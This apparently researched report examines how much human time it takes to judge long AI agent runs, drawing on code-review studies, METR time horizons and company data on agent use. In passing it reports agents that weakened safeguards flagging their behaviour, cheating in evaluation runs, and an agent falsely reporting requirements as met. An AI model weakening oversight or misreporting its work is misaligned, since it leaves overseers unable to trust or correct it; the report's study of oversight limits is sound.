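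| 30% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The last column is higher because a forced guess looks the same as an informed verdict. If judges call a tie whenever they find nothing, the remaining verdicts are all correct, and each provides a full bit of information. This assumes that judges never report a fault that isn't there, which is optimistic.

### Lines per hour at Cisco

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes a study at Cisco Systems that ended in 2006. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to the company's conferencing software, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines in total. The article advises reviewers to read at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It says they should expect to find about 15 faults an hour.

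This advice comes from Smart Bear, which sold the software that Cisco used for the reviews. The evidence is also thinner than the total of 2,500 reviews suggests, because the researchers counted faults in only 300 of them, chosen at random. According to Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, they didn't fully trust the tool's fault records, so they used the review discussions instead. They counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review as a fault. Even with this broad definition, 61% of the sampled reviews had no faults.

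The main argument for small reviews is that reviewers found far fewer faults per line in changes of more than 200 lines. But this would happen even if reviewers were no worse at reviewing large changes. A reviewer who finds 15 faults an hour and spends an hour on each change will find 75 faults per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change. The same arithmetic affects the advice on reading speed, because at 15 faults an hour, someone who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 faults per thousand lines and someone who reads 900 finds 17. Smart Bear's data fit this explanation. Conley reports that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 faults an hour, whatever their size, and that the study described the rate as constant.

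Developers also chose the size of each change. Large changes may include a lot of moved or generated code, which has few faults per line, and more careful programmers may submit smaller changes. The study can't separate these effects from the effect of size on the reviewer.

Even at a constant hourly rate of detection, a judge with limited time finds a smaller share of the faults in a larger change. According to the article, new code should have at least 50 faults per thousand lines. At 15 faults an hour, a reviewer with one hour could find all ten faults in 200 lines, but only 15 of the 50 in 1,000 lines.

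The time limit would also matter for comparisons of long work. The article derives it partly from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour, but it adds that concentration generally declines after 60 to 90 minutes. The GDPval graders' average of 109 minutes is above that range. A ten-hour comparison would need at least seven sessions of up to 90 minutes, and the judge would have to remember or reread material from earlier sessions.

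In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change, and reviewers found hardly any faults in these changes. Smart Bear attributes this to authors noticing and fixing their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical. Smart Bear checked 300 of these reviews and found many in which reviewers argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code, but it did not publish how often they found faults in the lines with notes. The question matters for agent work because agents often describe what they have done, and a judge who relies on that description saves time but may check only what it mentions.

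### Experiments on reviewers, speed and size

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran a randomized experiment at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

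None of these choices significantly affected how many faults the reviewers found per line, though the researchers stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections because those reviewers were finding too few faults. Larger teams took significantly more working time. The median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including the author's time, which works out to 6.6 person-hours for a typical unit of 300 lines. Only 13 inspections used four reviewers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives little reason to expect that doubling the number of judges would make up for a larger change.

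Who reviewed the code mattered more than how many people did. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), a statistical model of the same 88 inspections explained about half of the variation in the number of faults found, based on the part of the compiler, the size of the code and whether either of two particular reviewers was present. Team size and the number of sessions added little. For comparisons of agent work, this suggests spending money on finding good judges before hiring more of them.

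Most of the issues that reviewers raised in these inspections weren't faults. On average, only 13% of the issues they noted while working alone were true faults, meaning problems that affected how the program ran. Of the issues recorded at meetings, 60% were about matters such as readability and coding style, and another 22% needed no change. Some reviewers always raised style issues and others never did, so one of each could easily disagree about which of two programs is better, even if they had found the same true faults.

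Porter and colleagues did not control the size of the code or the speed of reading. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) examines speed in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the faults, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the faults. If a decisive fault were as easy to find as an average one, that detection rate would give a judge an accuracy of just over 75%.

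These programmers were following the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work, as described in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016). They already knew what the program should do and how they had written it. Someone judging an agent's code has to learn both, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast. But an outsider may notice a mistaken assumption that the author would miss again.

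*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, comes closest to testing the effect of size directly. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, each reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The researchers had added faults to the code, so they knew which ones reviewers missed.

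| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Faults | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Share of faults found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

Some of these faults were harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared faults of a single type. The code passed two values to a function in the wrong order in one place in the small change and two places in the large change, A. Reviewers found this mistake 76% of the time in the small change and 32 to 40% in the large one. By the formula above, judge accuracy would fall from 88% to about 68%.

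Tiredness could have contributed, since everyone reviewed the small change first, but it was probably not the main reason. Reviewers found the swapped values about as often when change A came last as when it came second. The results may overstate how well people review large changes, because they include only reviewers who finished. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 24 dropped out during the first large one and 13 during the second. A paid judge who loses patience may submit a hasty verdict instead of quitting.

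Reviewers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and 3 seconds per line on change A, so they may have missed more faults on change A because they read it faster. Baum and colleagues say they can't distinguish between mental overload, haste and lower motivation as explanations. Review time was the factor most strongly associated with the number of faults found, with about one more fault for every additional 15 minutes of review.

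Some faults also demand more of a reviewer's memory. Reviewers with a larger working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, were somewhat better at finding faults that involved several parts of the code (rank correlation 0.24). For faults visible in one place, the correlation was almost zero. The students who tried to explain failed agent runs had to connect events that were often dozens of steps apart, so memory may matter more for that work than it did in this code review.

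### Large reviews at Microsoft

Data from ordinary reviews at Microsoft show a weaker effect of size. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford) reports that code authors found a smaller share of comments useful when a review covered more files, but the decline became noticeable only at 20 or more files. This measures how useful the comments were, not how many problems reviewers missed, so a reviewer who skimmed 30 files and made one useful comment would get a perfect score.

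Only about 15% of the review comments pointed to a possible fault, while at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain. A review can therefore be useful to the code's author without making a hidden fault much more likely to be found.

Familiarity with the code had a larger effect. When people reviewed a part of the code for the first time, code authors found 33% of their comments useful, compared with about 67% by the third time. In RLHF, a judge may see a different project in every comparison, and would then always be a first-time reviewer. Assigning the same judge to several tasks in one project would help.

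### When AI writes the code

Even before AI agents wrote much code, developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, according to a 2013 survey cited by Czerwonka and colleagues. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened at a software company when the amount of code grew quickly. In June 2025, the company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that have been added to the shared code). The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

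Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Careful review grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, which had tripled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The number with a written comment still rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review, and most of the extra pull requests received a quick approval or only an automated review.

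Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the rate of follow-up fixes did not rise either. Lighter review may have done little harm, perhaps because human reviewers had not been catching many serious faults or because automated reviewers caught them instead. But counts of reversals and follow-up fixes leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet or that developers fix much later. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

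An older study suggests that less thorough review can leave more faults to fix after release. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) counted the faults fixed in the six months after each of four releases of three large open-source projects. They estimated that parts of the software with little discussion in review had up to five more faults than similar parts with active discussion. They estimated up to two more faults in parts where many changes had skipped review, though this link was significant in only two of the four releases. These are correlations, and the parts with little review may have had other problems.

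At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is elapsed time, so much of it may be waiting. Reviewers also wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-labeled pull requests but did not ask for more rounds of revision. The researchers could not fully account for how complex the changes were, so AI authorship may not be the reason for the delay.

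Studies of agents' pull requests elsewhere had different results. According to He and colleagues' summary, agents' changes merge faster than people's, but reviewers accept them less often. Reviewers may quickly approve the simple changes and reject many of the harder ones, which would explain both findings. In that case, merge speed would be a poor measure of how long it takes to judge difficult work carefully.

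### Spending more time or accepting more errors

The research on code review suggests that judges who get a fixed amount of time miss more faults as the work gets longer. Giving them time in proportion to the length may let them keep finding the same share of faults, but each comparison then costs more.

A simple model shows how the two options compare. Suppose a judge's chance of finding the decisive fault depends on the time spent per line:

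d = 1 − e^(−k × t / L),

where t is the time spent, L is the number of lines and k measures how quickly the judge finds faults. For an invented example, suppose an hour on some amount of code gives a 60% chance of finding the fault. The table shows what happens as the code gets longer, with the cost of the same total information relative to the cost for the original amount of code.

| Length of code | Chance of finding the fault in an hour | Judge accuracy | Cost with one hour per judgment | Cost with time in proportion to length |
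|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 37% | 68% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 9% | 54% | 50 | 10 |

In this model, if the code is ten times as long and judges are still limited to an hour, each verdict costs the same as before but contains so little information that a developer needs 50 times as many. Giving judges ten hours per verdict would cost a fifth as much in total.

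This result depends on forcing judges to choose. If they can call a tie when they find nothing, one-hour judgments cost only 6.9 times as much for code ten times as long, which is cheaper than using ten-hour judgments. The developer can then set aside the ties instead of training on guesses. However, each extra comparison needs another pair of agent runs, and this calculation leaves out their computing cost.

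Baum and colleagues' experiment provides a rough check on the model. If time per line were all that mattered, the detection rate for swapped values would fall from 76% in the small change to 22% in change A, but reviewers found 35%. They may have saved time in change A by skipping blocks of code that had only moved, or they may have reviewed the small change slowly because they were still getting used to the software. Detection fell no more than the drop in time per line would explain, so the experiment gives no clear sign that large changes make reviewers less effective in other ways.

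Based on the same experiment, reviewing two changes like change A would take 48 minutes, 2.8 times as long as the 17 minutes for two small ones. With forced choices, the reviewing time per bit of information is about 15 times as long, close to the 16-fold increase in the number of lines. With ties allowed, it is about six times as long. Reading the larger changes faster therefore saved reviewers a lot of time per judgment, but it saved almost no time per bit unless they could say that they had found nothing.

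### Choosing between two runs

Comparing two outputs can be easier than searching for faults, because judges don't need to find everything wrong with either one. If the worse run has three independent faults and a judge has a 30% chance of finding each, the judge has a 66% chance of finding at least one. A flaw that both outputs share usually doesn't affect the choice. Seeing two solutions side by side can also show judges where to look. If only one includes a particular check, they can ask whether the other needs it.

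But longer work gives both agents more chances to make mistakes. If each run has several faults, a judge who finds two in the better run and one in the worse run may choose wrongly, even though all three faults are real. False alarms have a similar effect. The formula (1 + d) / 2 applies only when one decisive fault separates two otherwise equal runs. Code review does not measure how well people weigh many faults against each other.

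Testing can also make up for careless reading. Baum and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code, while a judge of an agent's program can usually run it. Running it may reveal a crash within seconds, however long the program is. Testing helps much less with faults that appear only in rare conditions, and many reports and research projects have no equivalent test.

The sizes also differ greatly. The experiment's largest change had 490 lines, close to the median of 471 changed lines in the reference solutions for ExpertCrowd-SWE. At 200 lines an hour, a judge would need nearly five hours to review two such solutions. Two versions of the 15,000-line application from the first section would take 150 hours, almost as long as the 160 hours a skilled person would need to build it. Nobody has tested whether people can keep up the same detection rate over weeks of reading. The agents' records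 are also hard to review because the relevant evidence may be a single command among thousands of routine steps.

Training may also make the remaining faults harder to find. The faults in these studies were ordinary mistakes or ones that researchers had added. An agent trained on human verdicts, by contrast, loses reward for the faults that judges notice but not for those they miss, so the missed ones will tend to make up a larger share of the faults that remain. A detection rate measured before training could therefore overstate how well the same judges would do afterward, even on work of the same length.

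## What AI companies report about task length and human review

How far human judges are falling behind depends on how long agents' tasks are now and how much of the work people check. The best-known measure of length is METR's time horizon for a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Anthropic and its rivals have since released stronger models.

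The error bars are very wide. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours, so the top of that range is an extrapolation. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

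The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The true doubling time could also differ from the estimate if METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

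METR originally estimated that the length of tasks agents can do doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If judging time grows in proportion to task length, a comparison of the longest tasks agents can do will take 3.3 times as long after a year at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one.

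Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people don't represent equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Two runs of the same task can differ in outcome only on the mixed tasks, and those outcomes differ at most half the time on average. A judge comparing pairs of runs would therefore see a success and a failure in at most one pair in six. In the other pairs, the judge would have to choose between two successes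 or two failures, which usually requires closer inspection.

### The tasks people give to agents

Time horizons describe what agents can do on a test, while OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes what customers ask of Codex, its agent for programming and other work. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for work of more than an hour and 25.6% for work of more than eight hours.

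These figures are shares of users, and the share of requests could be far smaller. For example, a user who makes 100 requests, each with a 0.3% chance of exceeding eight hours, has a 26% chance of making at least one that does. An AI model estimated the task lengths from the records, and OpenAI advises treating the estimates as directional.

OpenAI has published more detail about its own researchers. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), has the same main title as one from September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

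| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models for users.

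Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. An S-shaped curve like METR's, drawn through the two October figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A curve based on two points is uncertain, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar result from the companies' data. Naam estimates that on METR's scale the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

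Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Some overstatement is plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from general benchmark scores, and when Naam matched the models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfill. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

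The internal figures suggest that human judges have a harder job than the short horizons imply. Researchers delegate tasks of four to eight hours, and most of these fail or need help. Roughly one in five tasks of about 15 minutes also goes wrong, so a company can't check only the long runs.

### How much work one person could check

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that its research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans worked. By October, the organization averaged 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A workday is eight hours, so each researcher had, on average, about 46 hours of agent work to follow every day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged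 at least four agents running at once.

A researcher who spent eight hours a day only reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. GDPval's graders spent 27% of the task length comparing finished deliverables. If checking a single deliverable takes half that time and agents work as fast as people, checking everything would take about six hours a day, or 18 hours if agents work three times as fast.

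The real need is probably lower, because running time includes failed attempts that a researcher can discard at a glance, and some agents are subagents whose work another agent combines. But researchers also have other things to do, so at this volume they almost certainly leave much of the agents' work unread.

A second run to compare with the first would add computing costs. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, while eight hours of a judge's time at $60 an hour costs $480. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than its list prices, but extra runs could still cost more than the judge.

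OpenAI's clearest figure on human involvement is that, in the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours. This figure doesn't measure review, because an intervention can be a short correction from someone who has read very little of the record. Interventions also complicate comparisons, because when two researchers each steer an agent through the same task, a judge who prefers one result is partly judging the researchers.

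Interventions might still be better feedback than verdicts on finished work because they can identify the specific mistake, as when a researcher tells an agent at step 40 that it is using the wrong dataset. If a judge rejects the final report, the training data for a reward model may not show which of hundreds of steps was at fault. Correcting the agent takes no extra time if the researcher was already following the run.

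Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In an example Anthropic published, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Deciding whether a fix is good enough doesn't require a second run, as a comparison would, but it gives less protection against standards gradually slipping. The decision could take seconds or hours, depending on how much of Claude's testing the engineer repeats.

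### Unneeded or unaffordable review

When people check only part of an agent's work, they may have good reason to trust the rest, or they may have run out of time. Readers can't tell which from running times and success rates. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find agents well worth having even after the time they spend on checking.

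Light review may also be enough for some tasks, as it seemed to be at the company studied by He and colleagues. People can soon see whether an agent has successfully restarted a stalled training run, but a subtle error in the analysis of an experiment can go unnoticed for months.

Unsupervised agents sometimes do things that are clearly harmful. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior. A company that relies on automated monitoring to choose which runs people read would have trouble noticing this.

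A company could find out whether the missing review matters by fully reviewing a random sample of unchecked runs. If reviewers who reliably catch serious faults found none in 300 runs, the share of unchecked runs with such a fault would probably be below 1%. Reading a typical coding agent's record takes 108 minutes, so reviewing 300 would take 540 hours and cost $32,400 at $60 an hour. A large laboratory could afford that, but runs lasting several days would cost far more to read.

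METR uses a more selective method for its own tests. It runs an agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in total, and uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. If the records were as long as a typical coding agent's, one person would need about 45 weeks to read them all. Reviewing only the flagged runs makes the job possible, but people may never see a kind of cheating that the first stage misses.

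### Where automated verdicts replace human ones

Newsroom America reports that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable solutions. If a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known one, the training system can reward the agent without anyone comparing two runs. The time needed to judge a run then depends on computers, and a longer record requires no extra human reading.

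This method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Human judgment is the obvious substitute, but these tasks also require the most time and expertise to judge. OpenAI's reports on agent use don't cover the feedback that trained the agents, so they don't show how many human comparisons of long runs the company still collects.

METR faced the same problem when it extended its tests, and had to use its own staff's judgment again as the tasks became more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse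 than people.

Many of the companies' figures also rely on automated verdicts. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out runs with uncertain outcomes. Leaving out those runs can make agents look better than they are. Suppose 70 of 100 runs have clear outcomes and 35 of those succeed, for a success rate of 50%. If only ten of the 30 uncertain runs succeeded, the true rate would be 45%. Long, open-ended tasks probably have more uncertain outcomes, so the error may grow with task length. Anthropic's 26% figure relies partly on ratings by Claude, the model whose contribution it measures.

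Companies also decide what outsiders may publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the report. Naam criticizes Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI, and this difference is partly why public data gives a fuller picture of OpenAI.

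### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Much of the selection had therefore happened before outside mathematicians saw anything.

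The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. To write this code, an author states the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. It checks every step, including routine calculations late in a long proof. For these proofs, the computer does the part of reviewing that grows most directly with length.

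People still have to check that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. For example, a theorem may be meant to cover all networks of a certain kind, but the code might accidentally add a condition that no network can meet. The computer will correctly accept the proof, even though the theorem applies to no networks. A mathematician can often find such a mistake by reading only the definitions and the statement, not the proof. People also have to decide whether the result is new and important, and whether the explanation helps anyone understand it.

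In the cost identity, checked code mainly reduces r, the time to take in one output. Suppose a 30-page proof takes 20 minutes a page to verify by hand, while its definitions and statement take an hour to check. Checked code then cuts the reading time for comparing two proofs from 20 hours to two. If both proofs pass the check, a judge who wants the clearer or more useful one still has to read further.

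The remaining 400 or so manuscripts had no such code. Verifying them at ten hours each would take one person 4,000 hours, or about two working years, and few people can judge work across so many fields. OpenAI published the manuscripts, which left much of this work to mathematicians outside the company.

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. A reader who checked only a dependent manuscript and took the earlier result as given could have found every step sound. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts the same day. The withdrawals and revisions affected 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only problems found within a day of the release, and OpenAI made further fixes later in October.

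## Tests of ways to make long comparisons cheaper

Most agent work has no equivalent of a proof checker, but developers can try to lower a term in the cost identity: the number of pairs n, the judges per pair m, the hourly pay w, the time c to understand a task, or the time r to take in one output. Judging a sample of the parts and using one reading for many verdicts both worked for book summaries. Researchers have tested other methods, though mostly on material far shorter than a day of agent work.

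### Ranking several outputs

A judge who compares two outputs gives one verdict, worth at most one bit. Ranking four outputs can give more information because they have 24 possible orders. If every order is equally likely and the judge makes no mistakes, ranking k outputs gives log₂(k!) bits. Ranking also spreads c over more outputs. The last column below uses the bug-fix example, with ten minutes to understand the problem and five to check each change.

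| Outputs ranked | Bits | Readings per bit | Minutes per bit for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Computing costs fall at the same rate as readings, because ranking four runs takes 0.9 runs per bit instead of two.

These savings are upper limits, because judges will often get the order of two nearly equal outputs wrong and have to remember everything they are ranking. Reading four bug-fix records in full would take more than seven hours, so the judge would have to compare the last record with one read hours earlier.

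Ranking can make judges less consistent even on short texts. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries, then switched to a new interface and ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. The new task took longer, and kappa for the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Unfamiliarity with the new interface probably explains part of the drop, since the annotators had used the old one for six months and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

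*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes SeqRank, in which a judge builds a ranking one comparison at a time. In its better version, the judge compares each new run with the best one so far, so N verdicts require N + 1 runs instead of 2N. If the new run wins, SeqRank treats it as also better than every run the previous best had beaten. With many runs, this gives an average of two ordered pairs per verdict, versus 1.39 when the judge compares each run with the one before it.

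The gain is smaller on long tasks, where a developer can afford only a few runs. With four runs, three verdicts give 3.8 pairs on average. The inferred pairs give the reward model more examples but contain no new information from the judge. For long tasks, saving the judge from rereading the favorite is more useful, provided the judge still remembers it.

With equal numbers of simulated verdicts, comparing each new run with the favorite raised rewards by 29% in robot movement tasks and success rates by 25% in tasks such as opening a door. The simulated judges never made mistakes, which matters because one wrong verdict can affect several pairs. If a newcomer wrongly beats a favorite that had beaten five other runs, up to six pairs are wrong. Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated robot from scratch, and its reward was 48% higher than with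 ordinary pairs. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for ordinary pairs. Such ratings deserve some caution, since all six annotators in a study by Gooding and colleagues called a word-highlighting tool useful, although one had never used it.

SeqRank also assumes that preferences don't form cycles. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) checked this using an expert's 135 comparisons of websites that agents had built from design files. The expert's preferences formed cycles 4.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices among three outputs. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for a single judge, at least on websites.

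### Grouping runs and pointing out differences

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let judges compare groups of robot videos. The screen shows similar behaviors close together, and judging one group better than another produces several preferences at once. Ten specialists in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary one for 21 minutes each to teach a simulated robot to hop forward. With the group interface, they gave 87% more preferences, and the share of wrong ones fell from 12.8% to 10.8%, but they found it harder to use.

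Each preference from a group may be less useful for training, however. In simulations that limited every method to the same number of preferences, computer-suggested groups led to worse training than ordinary pairs. Groups that the simulated judge had helped choose did slightly better than pairs, but the difference could be chance. The method also relies on people taking in many videos at a glance, and they would have to read research reports one by one.

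Other interfaces are designed to help the judge notice more in each pair. The system in *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) marked key moments and unusual features in videos of a robot arm moving cans. It also chose the order of the pairs and prompted inconsistent judges to take a break. Half of the 42 participants used this system, and the other half used a plain one. Each judged 115 pairs, including ten repeats. The group with the added help gave the same verdict on a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the other group. However, they took 1,877 seconds to finish the whole job, compared with 1,350.

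If mistakes on repeated pairs are independent, these rates correspond to accuracies of 94% and 88%, or 0.68 and 0.47 bits per verdict. The information per verdict rises by 43% and the time by 39%, so the judging time per bit hardly changes. The system could still save money on agent work, because the same information takes fewer verdicts and therefore fewer runs. But judges may also become more consistent because the highlights draw their attention to the same features each time, whether or not those features matter most.

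A better display can at least speed up searching through agent records. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about long runs. They were 74 seconds faster than with an existing viewer on questions about the files an agent had produced, and 59 seconds faster on questions about how it had spent its time. There was no statistically significant gain on the other three kinds of question, including debugging, which is probably closest to a judge's work.

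### More precise questions

Rubrics can raise agreement among judges and so reduce the number needed per pair. For LH-Bench, front-end engineers wrote four rubrics about events that anyone can check in the record, such as whether the agent had created a file of shared design styles before building the page components. Three AI models scored 92 runs, and their average kappa was 0.60 with the engineers' rubrics and 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model.

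This agreement is between automated judges, not people. Claude and GPT agreed with each other about equally well under both sets of rubrics (0.63 and 0.64), so nearly all the improvement came from pairs that included Gemini. Having half as many rubrics may also have raised agreement. More seriously, kappa between the automated judges and the human expert on individual runs was only 0.08 for the finished websites and 0.06 for the process. The expert and the automated judges did agree on which of three agents was worst overall, so the automated scores may be good enough to rank agents but not to choose between two runs.

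Gupta and Chandwani did not have people score the runs with both sets of rubrics, so their experiment can't show how many human judges a good rubric would save. There is better evidence about human judges from the researchers who audited failed computer tasks against yes-or-no criteria. Their agreement was high, though the choice of cases probably raised it.

Rubrics also take time to write. If experts spend 40 hours writing one that applies to 1,000 runs, that work adds 2.4 minutes per run. If every week-long project needs its own rubric and has only four runs, the same 40 hours adds ten hours per run.

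### AI help for human judges

An AI model can read a long record in minutes, then summarize it, flag suspicious steps or write a critique. The judge then has less to read, which lowers r. OpenAI tested AI-written critiques of summaries in 2022 and of code in 2024, and both times the critiques helped people notice more flaws. Newer studies also examine what happens when the AI's help is wrong.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. The participants saw the ordinary record for every answer, and for half of the answers they also had a checklist. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked which requirements the agent had met, and linked to the evidence.

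| | Ordinary record | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two of 48 verdicts, and with so few people the time savings could also be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant, but it has a plausible cause. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the judge saw a green check mark.

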